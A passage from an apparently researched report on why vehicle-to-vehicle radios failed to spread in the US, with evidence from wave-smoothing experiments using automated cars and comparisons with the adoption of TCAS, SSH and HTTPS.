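The loss of spectrum did more harm to more ambitious uses. The Institute of Transportation Engineers told the FCC that the smaller band would probably rule out messages in which cars share what their sensors detect or coordinate their manoeuvres. Industry groups asked for another 40 MHz for these messages. The FCC refused in its final rules for C-V2X, *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), and advised the industry to test the limits of the existing 30 MHz first.

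ITS America and the state highway officials had meanwhile taken the FCC to court. They argued that the 1998 Act limited the FCC's power over the band, that the agency lacked expertise in road safety, and that it had ignored the offer of five million radios. The court rejected these arguments in August 2022. It reasoned that the Act required the FCC only to consider transport's needs, and that judging how much spectrum an activity requires is the FCC's ordinary work. It also found that the offer of five million radios didn't rebut the FCC's point that even a fully developed system would not need the whole band.

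The judges asked only whether the FCC had acted reasonably and explained itself, and they deferred heavily to its technical forecasts, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the split was wise. The Department of Transportation had opposed the plan when the FCC was considering it, but in court the Department of Justice joined the FCC's defence on behalf of the whole executive branch.

### A slow change of radios

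For more than four years after choosing C-V2X, the FCC kept technical rules it had written for DSRC, so anyone who wanted to use the new radio needed a waiver. ITS Digest's *FCC Announces Connected Vehicle Spectrum Waiver* reports that a group including Audi, Ford, Jaguar Land Rover and the transport departments of Utah and Virginia requested one. The group applied on 13 December 2021, according to the FCC, and received the waiver sixteen months later, on 24 April 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules* (2023) quotes the FCC's explanation that insisting on the DSRC rules "would be contrary to the public interest".

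NHTSA withdrew its proposed mandate on 20 November 2023, citing a new V2V technology and the FCC's changes to the rules for the band. NHTSA had based its technical requirements, and its forecasts of how many crashes V2V would prevent, on DSRC. It concluded that it could not reasonably revise the proposal at that time and needed significant further analysis before deciding whether any V2V standard was appropriate. It still saw "tremendous promise" in the technology.

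The FCC adopted its final rules for C-V2X a year later, in November 2024, and they took effect in February 2025. The rules gave DSRC users until 14 December 2026 to switch to C-V2X or stop using DSRC. The FCC declined to compensate these users, according to Fitzgerald and Harper's *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*. Utah's transport department had told the FCC that it couldn't turn off the DSRC units in its vehicles remotely, and planned to replace them at night to limit disruption.

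Few others had much equipment to replace. In February 2025, the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) counted 124 active licensees and called two decades of DSRC deployment "extremely sparse". These licences cover roadside equipment, so the count excludes radios in cars. Eighty-two of the licensees had failed to confirm that they had left the lower part of the band. The FCC thought that many of these had probably either had no equipment registered there or stopped using it without telling the agency. C-V2X was not widely deployed either. Twenty-eight licensees had permission to use it before the final rules took effect, and in November 2024 the FCC wrote that deployments were "only just beginning".

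### Which explanations fit the dates?

People have blamed the failure on the lack of benefit to first buyers, competition between two radio technologies, a mandate that was never finished, better radar and cameras, and demand for unused spectrum. These factors emerged at different times.

| Period | Band | Radio standards | Mandate | US cars sold with DSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2012 | Reserved for transport | DSRC | None proposed | None |
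| 2013–2016 | In doubt | DSRC, joined by C-V2X in September 2016 | Announced in 2014, proposed in December 2016 | None |
| 2017–2020 | In doubt, then divided | DSRC and C-V2X | Set aside but not withdrawn | Cadillac CTS |

From 2004 to 2012 carmakers didn't install vehicle-to-vehicle radios, even though they had a reserved band and a single standard, and no proposed mandate gave them a reason to wait. The rivalry with C-V2X, the unfinished mandate and the campaign for more Wi-Fi spectrum all came too late to explain those years.

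The lack of benefit to the first buyer fits the dates best because it existed from the beginning. But we would also expect the same early years if the technology was not ready, or was not worth its price even if every vehicle had it. Skorup's account of a few small firms making slow progress is consistent with either.

Toyota's change of plan is better evidence of a start-up problem. Toyota had thought DSRC was good enough for most of its cars, but then stopped, partly because other carmakers hadn't committed to it. Toyota also blamed the spectrum, so its decision doesn't show which problem mattered more.

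C-V2X hindered deployment later. Once there were two incompatible radios, a carmaker could pick the wrong one, and NHTSA could no longer finish its rule without reconsidering the technology. The delay over the mandate probably made this worse. The Obama administration proposed the rule in its last weeks, the Trump administration neither finished nor withdrew it, and the Biden administration withdrew it almost seven years after publication. In the meantime, carmakers risked a rule requiring DSRC if they chose C-V2X, or losing their spectrum if they chose DSRC.

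Radar and cameras weakened the case for V2V more gradually. By 2020, the FCC noted, they already provided emergency braking, warnings of nearby objects and alerts for merging lanes. A buyer benefits from them regardless of what equipment other cars have. Skorup also cited insurance research suggesting that automatic braking prevented more rear-end crashes than warnings did, and the V2V systems NHTSA had in mind would only have warned the driver. But when NHTSA withdrew the rule, it pointed out that radio signals still have an advantage around corners and in bad weather.

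These problems can be much worse together. Suppose radar and cameras provide half of V2V's benefit in the tipping model, leaving 50. The tipping point is then 60%. If there is also an even chance of losing the spectrum, the expected benefit falls to 25. That is less than the cost of 30, so adopting isn't worthwhile even if everyone else does.

Most likely, the first-buyer problem, perhaps along with immature technology, kept DSRC out of cars for the first decade. The attempts to get it started then failed because of the later problems.

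### The case against compulsory DSRC

Opponents of the mandate thought it would have kept a poor technology in use. In Skorup's view, government had designed DSRC down to details such as its channels and data rate. The mobile industry, which could choose its own standards, had gone through several generations of them since 1990. Planners in 1999 had imagined 32 services for DSRC, and by 2017 other technologies provided many of them, including route planning and parking payments. Skorup expected a mandated radio to stay in use for years after the market had switched to other technologies, and thought companies could make their devices compatible without being forced to.

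The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, accepted that some V2V mandate might be appropriate but opposed one that specified DSRC. It argued that the benefits would take decades to arrive, and that by then DSRC would look even more outdated. It also complained that DSRC, unlike other V2V standards, works only if other vehicles use it. This is a weak argument for C-V2X, because its direct messages also need another C-V2X radio to receive them, although a car can get some information through the mobile network.

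*Leave Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication to Innovators, Not Regulators* (2017), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, likewise suggested that dropping the rule might be right for safety innovation. Other opponents cared more about spectrum or security. RCR Wireless News listed both among the reasons for welcoming the rule's reported withdrawal in 2017, and named the consumer group Public Knowledge as a supporter of the withdrawal. When the FCC won in court in 2022, Public Knowledge praised it for no longer "bankrolling the auto industry's speculation" on these systems. NHTSA had proposed security rules for authenticating messages and detecting misbehaving devices, but the mandate would still have put a new radio link in every new car.

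The critics were right that a newer radio would overtake DSRC. If NHTSA had finished its rule in 2017, the FCC might later have had to choose between keeping an old radio and making the equipment in millions of new cars useless. But the FCC chose C-V2X partly because DSRC had not spread, and a mandate would have changed that.

Their faith in the market has proved less justified. In *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Statement on 5.9 GHz Band Decision* (2022), Jessica Rosenworcel, then head of the FCC, welcomed the court's ruling and said that vehicles had largely moved beyond DSRC to "newer, market-driven alternatives". That was a fair description of radar and cameras, but the market had produced very little for direct messaging between cars by the time the FCC wrote its final rules two years later.

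Supporters of the mandate thought this was predictable. After the 2017 reports, Consumer Watchdog called for enforceable federal standards because cars from different manufacturers must use the same "language", according to Next TV's *Trump to Withdraw Proposed V2V Mandate*. The state highway officials and the Institute of Transportation Engineers also worried about losing the rule. Wiley's lawyers said a mandate could lead to more deployment, but carmakers could deploy V2V without one.

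The two sides were partly arguing about different things. NHTSA proposed both to specify a radio and to require its installation. The critics' strongest arguments are against specifying the radio, whereas the start-up problem is a reason to require installation. The United States ended up with the opposite of what these arguments support, since the FCC specified the radio and nobody has to install it.

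### Other countries

Europe also failed to agree on a radio. In July 2019 the EU's member states rejected a rule that would have made a Wi-Fi-derived technology the common standard but would not have required cars to carry it. Volkswagen then began fitting that technology to the Golf as standard equipment. A large carmaker can start alone more easily than a small one because its own cars will meet each other more often. Toyota had already begun selling cars with V2V radios in Japan in 2015, also voluntarily. So some cars can get the radios without a mandate, though neither case shows that most would.

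An early start also doesn't guarantee that the radio will last. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* ("Will future vehicles have to carry C-V2X?") (范, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that European rules now allow either technology and that Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Mercedes have picked C-V2X as the next step. Japan is working on C-V2X standards too.

Few new cars in China have vehicle-to-vehicle communication, even though China avoided two of the American problems. It backed C-V2X instead of DSRC, and the government has promoted the technology instead of questioning its spectrum allocation. By early 2026 China had installed more than 11,000 smart roadside units. Yet in the first half of 2026, carmakers fitted C-V2X to only 344,000 new passenger cars, or 4.03% of the total. Even if 4% of all cars on the road had it, both cars would have it in only 0.16% of encounters between two cars.

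China's technical standards for C-V2X were voluntary, and 范 writes that carmakers were unwilling to pay for a safety feature that buyers don't notice. A manager at a C-V2X supplier said that some carmakers expect a big screen to sell more cars, even though the radio has become cheap. The supplier would benefit from a mandate, but the low figure supports the complaint. It suggests that a single radio and government support are not enough to overcome the first-buyer problem, although the radio has also had to compete with better radar and cameras in Chinese cars.

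China and India are now moving to make C-V2X mandatory. A Chinese draft standard published in July 2026 would require it in new commercial coaches and trucks 25 months after the standard takes effect, and an unnamed industry source told 范 that work had begun on a compulsory standard for vehicles in general. India plans to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, from October 2028. According to 范, India would be the first country to do so on a large scale.

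China is also promoting C-V2X through its crash-safety ratings. The 2027 version tightens three existing C-V2X tests, adds three more, and raises the required score for active safety from 70% to 80%. A better rating can help a carmaker sell its first equipped car even if no other car has the radio. The ratings therefore provide some of the immediate benefit that V2V has always lacked because it only works when both cars have it.

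## How much can a few cooperating vehicles do in ordinary traffic?

The first V2V radio installed in a car is no use to its driver. But an automated car can smooth the traffic behind it even if every other driver is human and has no special equipment. Researchers have tried this on a closed track and on a busy American interstate. They call traffic that mixes automated and human-driven vehicles "mixed autonomy".

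These experiments address stop-and-go waves, jams that can form without an accident, junction or other obstacle. A few automated cars in every hundred may be enough to weaken them, though the evidence is more limited from real roads than from the track.

### How a jam forms without an obstacle

When a driver in dense traffic slows slightly, the driver behind reacts a moment late and has to brake a little harder. The third driver brakes harder still, and some way back a car stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam travels backwards along the road as a wave. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual speed of these waves at 10 to 20 km/h and reports that some travel as far as 50 km. Cars may leave a jam at a rate up to 25% below the road's capacity, so a wave can reduce traffic flow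 as well as waste fuel.

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2008 by having 22 people drive around a 230-metre ring. Small variations in one car's speed grew as the drivers behind reacted, until a wave was moving around the ring, according to *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024).

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one car to the next. Let g be the size of one car's dip in speed divided by the dip of the car in front. The line is string stable if g is at most 1. If g is 1.1, a dip of 1 km/h becomes 6.7 km/h after 20 cars and 45 km/h after 40, which in dense traffic can mean a standstill. (The 10% growth is invented, and for real drivers g also depends on how quickly the speed changes.)

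### How one car can absorb the wave

If the cars ahead alternate between 20 seconds at 12 metres per second and 20 seconds at 4 metres per second, a car that keeps to a steady 8 metres per second covers the same 320 metres in each cycle. The gap in front of it grows by 80 metres while the cars ahead are moving fast and shrinks by the same amount while they are slow. The drivers behind follow at the same steady speed and lose no time.

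*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui et al., 2017) describes an earlier test of this idea with five cars on a closed course. The first car slowed as if it had met a jam, then sped up again. The third car had left a large gap, so it could keep its cruising speed throughout.

Choosing the right speed is difficult. A car that drives faster than the average speed of the traffic ahead will catch up and have to brake, which starts a new wave, while a slower car will leave a growing gap and delay the cars behind it.

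### The ring-road experiment

In 2016 Stern and colleagues repeated the Japanese experiment in Arizona with one controlled car. They put 21 cars (22 in one of the three runs) on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. A person always steered the controlled car, but in two of the runs a computer began controlling its speed once a wave had formed.

In run A, the computer held a target speed chosen by an observer and slowed down only when the car ahead came too close. In run B, a trained driver did the same without automation, following instructions such as to drive at 14 miles per hour unless safety required a lower speed. In run C, the computer set its own target to the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. It needed no information from outside the car.

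| Run | Control of the one car | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Hard braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer, with a target speed from an observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B | Trained driver, with a target speed from an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C | Computer, using only the car's own data | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

The figures cover all the cars on the ring and are the source of the often-repeated claim that one automated car in about twenty can cut fuel use by up to 40% and raise throughput by up to 15%. Run B shows that the benefit comes from how the car moves and doesn't require a computer.

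These percentages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because each compares the period just after the wave appeared with the best controlled period of the same run. In run A, the observer tried several target speeds, and 7.5 metres per second worked best. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car drove faster than the traffic, and the wave came back.

The throughput gain is the least certain result. On a ring with a fixed number of cars, throughput depends only on their average speed. In run A it was highest in the last period, after the researchers had switched the controller off, although the wave was returning by then. In run C it fell from 2,160 cars an hour before the wave to 1,755 with the wave, and then to 1,711 once the controller was on, even though smoother driving saved fuel.

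Stern and colleagues had also told the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the waves themselves. Some ordinary drivers probably do leave gaps. Nobody could overtake on the ring, so everyone had to follow the controlled car.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with carmakers, tested the idea on an open road. Its MegaVanderTest put 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Cameras on 40 poles tracked the vehicles on a 4.2-mile stretch.

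*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer design. A central computer estimated the state of the traffic and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A small computer in each car combined this target with data from the car's own sensors and overrode the factory cruise control, while the driver still steered.

The central computer received average speeds for half-mile segments from a commercial service, but the data was about three minutes old. A wave moving at 16 km/h travels half a mile in that time, so the planners had to correct for the delay. They also used reports that their own cars sent every second.

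The team could directly command acceleration in the fleet's Toyotas, but in the Nissans and Cadillacs it could only change the cruise control's speed and gap settings. Before the test, the team simulated two versions of the central planner and twelve of the car controller to find a combination that saved fuel in traffic waves and improved flow at bottlenecks without slowing free-flowing traffic.

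Even 100 cars are few on a road that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day, so the team sent them round in loops to keep them returning to the monitored stretch. Ameli and colleagues calculated that a single loop would add about 176 cars an hour to each set of traffic lights where the cars turned round. One of the left turns normally handled 355 an hour, so they chose two overlapping loops with different ends.

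A fleet car passed any given point about every 22 seconds. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) puts the fleet's share at 2.0–2.7% of all traffic, or 2.7–3.6% in the three lanes it used. But at most 58 cars were driving towards Nashville with the controller on at any one time. Some of the others were returning to the start, and drivers also switched the controller off before leaving the interstate. The share of cars that have the equipment can therefore be well above the share using it at a given moment.

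### What the interstate test measured

The clearest published measurement covers one car and one traffic wave. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used their own controller on one of the hundred cars, a Toyota. At each moment, the controller calculated three accelerations and applied the lowest. The first would keep the car far enough back to stop safely even if the car ahead braked as hard as it could, the second would move it towards the target speed, and the third would respond to the car ahead as gently as possible.

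Hayat and colleagues then used the cameras to compare traffic ahead of the Toyota with traffic behind it in the same lane. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² in the 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 m²/s² in the 400 metres behind, or 52% lower. In a lane without controlled cars, the wave continued through the same stretch.

The effect faded with distance. Measured over the first 600 metres behind the car, the variance was still 52% lower than ahead. Over the first 1,000 metres it was 22% lower, and over 1,400 metres it was 5% higher. (The paper's introduction reports a halving over 1.4 km behind the car, but its detailed figures don't support that.)

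Hayat and colleagues compare this favourably with the ring, where the smoothing covered only 260 metres. But the ring results use the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. By that measure, the interstate car reduced the variation in speeds by 31%, compared with 50–81% on the ring. A 31% reduction is still a large effect for one car on a four-lane road.

It's also only one example. The comparison assumes that the traffic behind would otherwise have looked like the traffic ahead, and other controlled cars on the road may have helped. The result is good evidence that the method can work outside a closed track, but it doesn't show how reliably.

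There is less evidence for the fleet as a whole. Nice and colleagues evaluated the hardware and software but explicitly did not assess how well the control methods worked. Ameli and colleagues, who mainly describe the planning, mention preliminary signs of a measurable effect on traffic. A web summary of a Berkeley post, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), gives a second-hand figure of 15–20% energy savings for cars near a controlled one. The saving over the whole road would be smaller if many drivers were too far away to benefit.

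### How small can the share be?

A simple extension of string stability shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each human driver multiplies a disturbance by g, while a controlled car passes on only a fraction r of it. If one car in every n is controlled, the disturbance shrinks over each group of n cars when r × gⁿ⁻¹ is less than 1. The table gives the smallest share of controlled cars that achieves this, assuming that they are evenly spaced. (The values of g and r are invented.)

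| Growth per human driver | Controlled car passes on 10% | Controlled car passes on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% (1 car in 48) | 6.7% (1 in 15) |
| 10% | 4.0% (1 in 25) | 12.5% (1 in 8) |
| 20% | 7.7% (1 in 13) | 25% (1 in 4) |

The answer varies more than tenfold across cases that share the same idea, so a threshold from a traffic simulation means little without its assumptions. The model of human driving determines how fast disturbances grow, and the control rule determines how much of each disturbance the automated car absorbs. Lane changes add disturbances that this calculation omits.

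The review by He and colleagues gives several reasons to distrust low thresholds. Some simulated drivers behave too steadily to reproduce the breakdowns that imperfect human driving causes. Many researchers have also tested their methods against a single wave, although real motorways often have several at once. The review distinguishes methods that use one or very few cars to absorb a particular wave from methods that continuously even out speeds. For the latter, it gives 4.5% of cars, or one in 22, as an example of the share needed. Some researchers now propose absorbing waves with a platoon of controlled cars, an approach that He and colleagues argue belongs with the methods that need many automated vehicles.

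If a lane carries 50 cars per kilometre, the 600 metres that the Toyota smoothed in Nashville would hold about 30 of them. As a rough estimate, evenly spaced controlled cars would therefore have to make up a little over 3% of traffic to cover the lane. Hayat and colleagues had expected 1–3%, or 30 to 100 human drivers for each controlled car. At 1%, the controlled cars in a lane would be 2 km apart, leaving plenty of room for the waves to grow back.

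Controlled cars won't be evenly spaced in real traffic. A driver benefits when at least one of the 30 cars ahead is controlled. If controlled cars make up a share p of traffic and are scattered at random, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰. That is 26% at a share of 1%, 60% at 3% and 96% at 10%, so wave smoothing follows the few-suffice curve.

### When cruise control makes waves worse

Adaptive cruise control, which many new cars already have, keeps a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead. Ameli and colleagues describe conventional systems as string-unstable and say they make traffic waves worse. In a 2020 study, George Gunter and colleagues tested adaptive cruise control on seven 2018 car models and found that all seven were string-unstable.

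Lee and colleagues note that manufacturers have designed these systems mainly for safety and comfort. Buyers notice those, but they don't suffer from the waves their cars pass on. In the calculation above, such cars have a g greater than 1. If their g is also higher than a human driver's, then the more of these cars there are, the more wave-smoothing cars the road will need.

The Nashville cars had ordinary adaptive cruise control too, until the team overrode it. The same radar, brakes and engine can therefore amplify a traffic wave or absorb it, depending on the software. You can tell very little about how smooth traffic will be from the number of cars with cruise control.

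### Designs that need many more cars

Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link between cars. When a car brakes, it sends a message to the one behind, which can start braking before its sensors detect the change. This allows the cars to follow each other closely without amplifying disturbances. The gain depends on having pairs of equipped cars, one directly behind the other.

Suppose cars normally pass a point two seconds apart, but an equipped car can follow another equipped car at one second. If a share p of cars are equipped and randomly mixed with the rest, the average interval is 2 − p² seconds. Lane capacity then changes as follows.

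| Share of cars with the system | Cars per hour in one lane | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 | none |
| 10% | 1,809 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1,837 | 2% |
| 50% | 2,057 | 14% |
| 80% | 2,647 | 47% |
| 100% | 3,600 | 100% |

A gain of 10% requires about 43% of cars to have the system. The intervals are again invented, and different ones would change the size of the gain. Steven Shladover and two colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 simulation, where cooperative cruise control did not raise capacity much until a moderate to high share of cars had it.

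Long platoons are rarer still. If a share p of cars is equipped and traffic is randomly mixed, the average unbroken run of equipped cars is 1/(1 − p) cars long, which is 1.25 cars at 20%, two at 50% and ten at 90%. The threshold falls if equipped cars can group together. On a four-lane road with equal traffic in each lane, if 20% of cars have the system and all of them use the same lane, they make up 80% of that lane's traffic. The lane could then carry 47% more cars. A road authority could arrange this by reserving a lane, without waiting for most drivers to buy the system.

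In 1997 a government-backed consortium showed that platoons can work when every car in them is equipped. It ran high-speed platoons on Interstate 15 in San Diego, using radio links between the cars. Lee and colleagues report that the programme had problems with infrastructure, communication and positioning, and ended in the late 1990s as research budgets tightened.

*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) distinguishes automated cars that respond only to the traffic ahead from connected ones that also respond to the traffic behind. A connected car can check whether its driving is smoothing the traffic behind it and adjust if it isn't. But if it relies on radio for that information, its performance depends on how many of the cars behind it can transmit.

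### Cut-ins, new waves and crashes

Driving slowly and steadily to absorb a wave may open gaps that anger other drivers or let cars cut in, according to an article from INFORMS (2023), an association for operations research. In the example above, the gap reached 80 metres. Each car that moves into the gap shortens it and may force the controlled car to brake.

This also happened to the controller in Nashville. Hayat and colleagues explain that a close cut-in, or very hard braking by the car ahead, could switch it off, and that it would engage only above 20 miles per hour. In slow traffic the driver sometimes had to follow the computer's commands by hand, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat. Stern and colleagues note that lane changes can cause waves but can also weaken them, because a car that leaves a lane leaves a gap behind. An experiment on a single-lane ring can't show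 which effect is larger.

Slowing traffic to remove one wave can create another. A 2010 test on the Dutch A12 motorway used variable speed limits to reduce the number of cars reaching a jam, as a wave-absorbing car does. The test removed waves but sometimes caused new ones further back, until the researchers allowed more space between the cars. He et al. say that this problem remains unsolved for methods that use a single car to absorb a particular wave, and that nobody has yet tested those methods on an open road.

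They also raise a more basic doubt about whether absorbing waves helps. In one common model of traffic, a car can absorb a wave for good only if fewer cars are arriving than the road can carry, and in that case the wave would eventually disappear by itself. The counterargument is that a jam often lets cars out more slowly than the road could carry them, so removing it can free enough capacity to keep traffic moving. That argument seems to apply to isolated waves but not to the repeated waves common in heavy congestion. Smoothing may still save fuel there, as it did in run C on the ring, without shortening trips.

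It is even less certain whether a few cooperating vehicles prevent crashes, because researchers have mostly measured speed, fuel and flow. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of morning traffic data from the Nashville cameras to study emissions. Hard braking, the closest thing to a safety measure in the ring results, fell by at least 74% in every run. That should mean fewer rear-end collisions, though extra lane changes could offset some of the gain. The Nashville fleet drove only 22,752 miles, far too few to measure an effect on crashes.

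### Why a few cars can be enough

A wave-smoothing car can start work alone because it responds to the car ahead, which its radar can detect whether or not that car has a radio. The Nashville fleet used a central computer and a mobile connection, but the consortium could supply both itself. Hayat and colleagues' controller could also work without them by estimating a suitable speed from the recent speed of the car in front.

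Its effect reaches other people because its motion limits theirs. A driver behind it in the same lane has to slow down when it does, without installing anything or even knowing that the car is automated. A V2V warning has no such force, since a car without a receiver carries on as before. (Software agents also differ from cars here, because they can often take their business elsewhere.)

Most of the benefit therefore goes to people who have paid nothing. If all 21 cars on the ring saved the same amount of fuel, the controlled car received less than 5% of the total saving. That gives buyers little reason to pay for the equipment, but a sponsor wouldn't have to equip many cars. The equipment Nice and colleagues used cost less than 3% of the price of each vehicle. Fitting it to 3% of cars would cost less than 0.1% of what all the cars are worth.

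On a road with several lanes, drivers can still overtake a car that is trying to slow them. He and colleagues describe a video of a Californian police car that prevented this by swerving from side to side across the motorway, holding the traffic behind it to about 70 km/h. They think police could use the same manoeuvre to absorb traffic waves. An ordinary-looking car can usually control only its own lane because it lacks a police car's authority.

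## How did other safety and security protocols become widely adopted?

V2V radios never spread far beyond their first buyers, but some other protocols that depend on other people's equipment are now almost universal. Airliners coordinate escape manoeuvres by radio, and browsers load nearly every page over an encrypted connection. Several internet protocols, however, have remained at half coverage or far less for decades. Four factors help explain the difference: what the first adopter gained, who paid, whether the protocol worked with older equipment, and what changed the pace of adoption.

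### Collision avoidance between aircraft

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and governments began work on a last defence against collisions when air traffic control fails. By the early 1970s several manufacturers had systems that worked in staged tests. According to *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*, a booklet from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, both the agency and the airlines were dissatisfied because the systems would have raised too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports and protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment.

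The design that succeeded used the transponders that other aircraft already carried. A transponder is a radio that replies to signals from air traffic control's radar. By the mid-1970s all airline and military aircraft had one, as did many private aircraft. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the FAA decided to develop in 1981, sends signals directly to these transponders. It calculates the time left before two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which they are closing. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots would meet in 36 seconds.

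The protection an aircraft gets from TCAS II, the version on airliners, depends on what the other aircraft carries.

| Equipment on the other aircraft | What the aircraft with TCAS II gets |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | Nothing |
| Transponder that doesn't report altitude | A warning to look for traffic |
| Transponder that reports altitude | A warning, then advice to climb or descend |
| TCAS II | The same, with the advice coordinated between the two aircraft |

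Coordination stops both aircraft from climbing into each other. Usually one detects the threat slightly earlier. If it chooses to climb, it sends a message that restricts the other to descending. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses.

If every aircraft has an altitude-reporting transponder and a share p also has TCAS II, the probability that at least one of the two aircraft in an encounter can take avoiding action is 1 − (1 − p)². At 10% adoption, that is 19%, compared with 1% for a design that requires both aircraft to carry the same equipment.

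Congress made TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system, compulsory on American airliners after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The FAA's 1989 rule gave airlines until the end of 1991 to install it on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, and Congress later extended the deadline to the end of 1993. The first units built to the finished standard entered regular service in June 1990, after the rule, so nobody knows how many airlines would have bought them voluntarily.

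The rule also covered foreign aircraft in American airspace. Long-range aircraft flying to Europe and Asia therefore had TCAS II before governments there required it, and some airlines outside the US later fitted it to their short-haul fleets. Europe made it compulsory from 2000. After a Saudi and a Kazakh aircraft collided in 1996, the UN's aviation agency required such a system worldwide from 2003. The agency also required altitude-reporting transponders, without which the system can't advise a pilot to climb or descend.

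The FAA's safety studies estimate that with TCAS there are less than 10% as many near mid-air collisions as there would be without it. This reduction depends on pilots following the system's advice. Pilots manoeuvred against it in a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a fatal collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. When one crew disobeys and the other obeys, both aircraft may climb or both may descend. A later version of the software can reverse its advice in more of these cases.

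### Getting a security protocol started

Few internet security protocols could rely on the other party already having the equivalent of a transponder. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studies the same start-up problem as Rohlfs, under the name "bootstrapping".

The earlier tipping model assumed that each new adopter adds the same benefit. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve with diminishing returns, where the first contacts add the most benefit. This can make adoption much easier to start. If the first 10% of users bring 55% of the full benefit, the tipping point in their formula falls from 30% to about 2%.

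Authentication, which proves who sent a message, is harder to spread because an unsigned message, like an agent without a credential, may be hostile or may just come from a non-adopter. A recipient who accepts unsigned messages gains almost nothing from the protocol, but one who rejects them loses contact with every non-adopter. If losing contact with everyone counts as a loss of 40 in the tipping model, an adopter loses 40 × (1 − p) on top of the usual 30, and the tipping point rises from 30% to 50%.

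Secure Shell (SSH), which lets people control a distant computer over an encrypted connection, largely avoided both problems. In *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, Rosasco and Larochelle call it one of the rare secure tools to have largely replaced an entrenched insecure one, telnet. They found that SSH did the same job as telnet while being easier to use, and that network externalities hardly held it back. People mostly use SSH to reach their own organisation's computers, so an organisation that switches gets nearly the full benefit at once. The software also records which servers have proved their identity and expects proof from them on later connections, so an attacker's best chance is the first connection.

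A technology that organisations adopt internally doesn't always spread further. Companies first bought fax machines to link their own offices, and those machines could also reach anyone else's. Organisations also adopted IPsec, a standard for encrypting any internet traffic, to let their staff connect from outside. But the software for this came with keys for a single server, so it gave the organisation no secure link to anyone else. Ozment and Schechter found that it did nothing to spread IPsec more widely.

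Other ways to start adoption include requiring everyone or one group to use the protocol, subsidizing it, coordinating its adoption, and bundling it with something that early adopters want. HTTPS eventually benefited from several of these.

### HTTPS and the power of browsers

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. It also lets a browser check that it has reached the right website, using a certificate the site gets from a recognised issuer. A site could benefit from HTTPS as soon as its visitors' browsers supported it, even if no other site used it. That should have made HTTPS easier to get into use than V2V, but most websites didn't use it for years after it became a standard in 2000.

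Online shops adopted HTTPS because Visa and Mastercard required it. Other sites faced a certificate price of between $20 and almost $1,000, extra computing, and an installation process that even knowledgeable people failed to complete. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone. The card companies' requirement secured payments but left the rest of the web far from a tipping point.

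In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default. Bucknall and colleagues, who studied these cases for lessons about agent protocols, credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates through a simpler process, browsers started warning users about insecure sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

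Google's figures, published in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), show that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The three changes came too close together to separate their effects using these figures. But the federal rule bound only government sites, so free certificates and browser warnings probably did more to spread HTTPS across the rest of the web.

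Browsers could become stricter about insecure connections as more websites adopted HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that when much of the web still used HTTP, a "Not Secure" label was the strongest warning that wouldn't spoil browsing. Many users overlooked the label, and it appeared only after the insecure connection had been made. In October 2026, Chrome began asking for permission before connecting insecurely, by default for all users. In an earlier trial covering public websites, the median user saw less than one such warning a week, whereas the same policy would have interrupted people constantly at 2015 levels of HTTPS adoption.

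The last few per cent of page loads without HTTPS still matter because an attacker needs only one. If 98% of page loads are secure and loads are independent, a person who loads 100 pages has an 87% chance of at least one insecure load. HTTPS is therefore close to a weakest-link measure for the individual user, even though each site can adopt it alone.

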